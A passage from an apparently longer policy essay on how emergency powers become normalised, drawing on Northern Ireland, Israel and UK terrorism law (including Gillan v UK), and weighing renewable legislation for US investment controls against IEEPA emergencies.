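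Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006). They argue that governments and judges wrongly assume they can keep emergencies separate from normal life. People get used to an exceptional power and officials build their routines around it, so it is already treated as normal when the next crisis begins. In 1922, Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act, which allowed detention without trial and was supposed to last one year. Parliament renewed the act annually until 1928, then for five years, and made it permanent in 1933. Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament now has to renew the declaration at least once a year, and has always done so.

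If a threat is permanent, a government could avoid this problem by asking the legislature for an ordinary law, with hearings, amendments and a full debate, instead of emergency powers. Britain eventually did this with terrorism. Parliament rushed through the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century. In 1996 a judge, Lord Lloyd, reviewed the country's terrorism legislation and recommended a permanent law, which Parliament passed in 2000.

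The permanent law was better in some ways, such as leaving out the power to banish people from one part of the United Kingdom to another, which the government had let lapse in 1998. But it was also much broader, because it covered every kind of terrorism rather than mainly the conflict in Northern Ireland. It allowed the police to search people without suspicion in areas that a senior officer chose, for up to 28 days at a time with a minister's approval. Starting in February 2001, London's police authorized these searches across the whole city and renewed the authorization every 28 days for years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010, in *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom*.

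Gross and Ní Aoláin's warning therefore applies to ordinary laws as well as emergencies. Codification makes legislators take responsibility for a restriction and stops presidents from renewing it each August as a temporary measure. But it can also make an exceptional power seem normal, and a deadline does little to prevent that if the officials who use the power can renew it themselves. For the investment controls, a law that Congress has to renew is probably better than either a permanent law or a yearly emergency. But Congress would also have to stop presidents from using IEEPA to bring the controls back after they expire.
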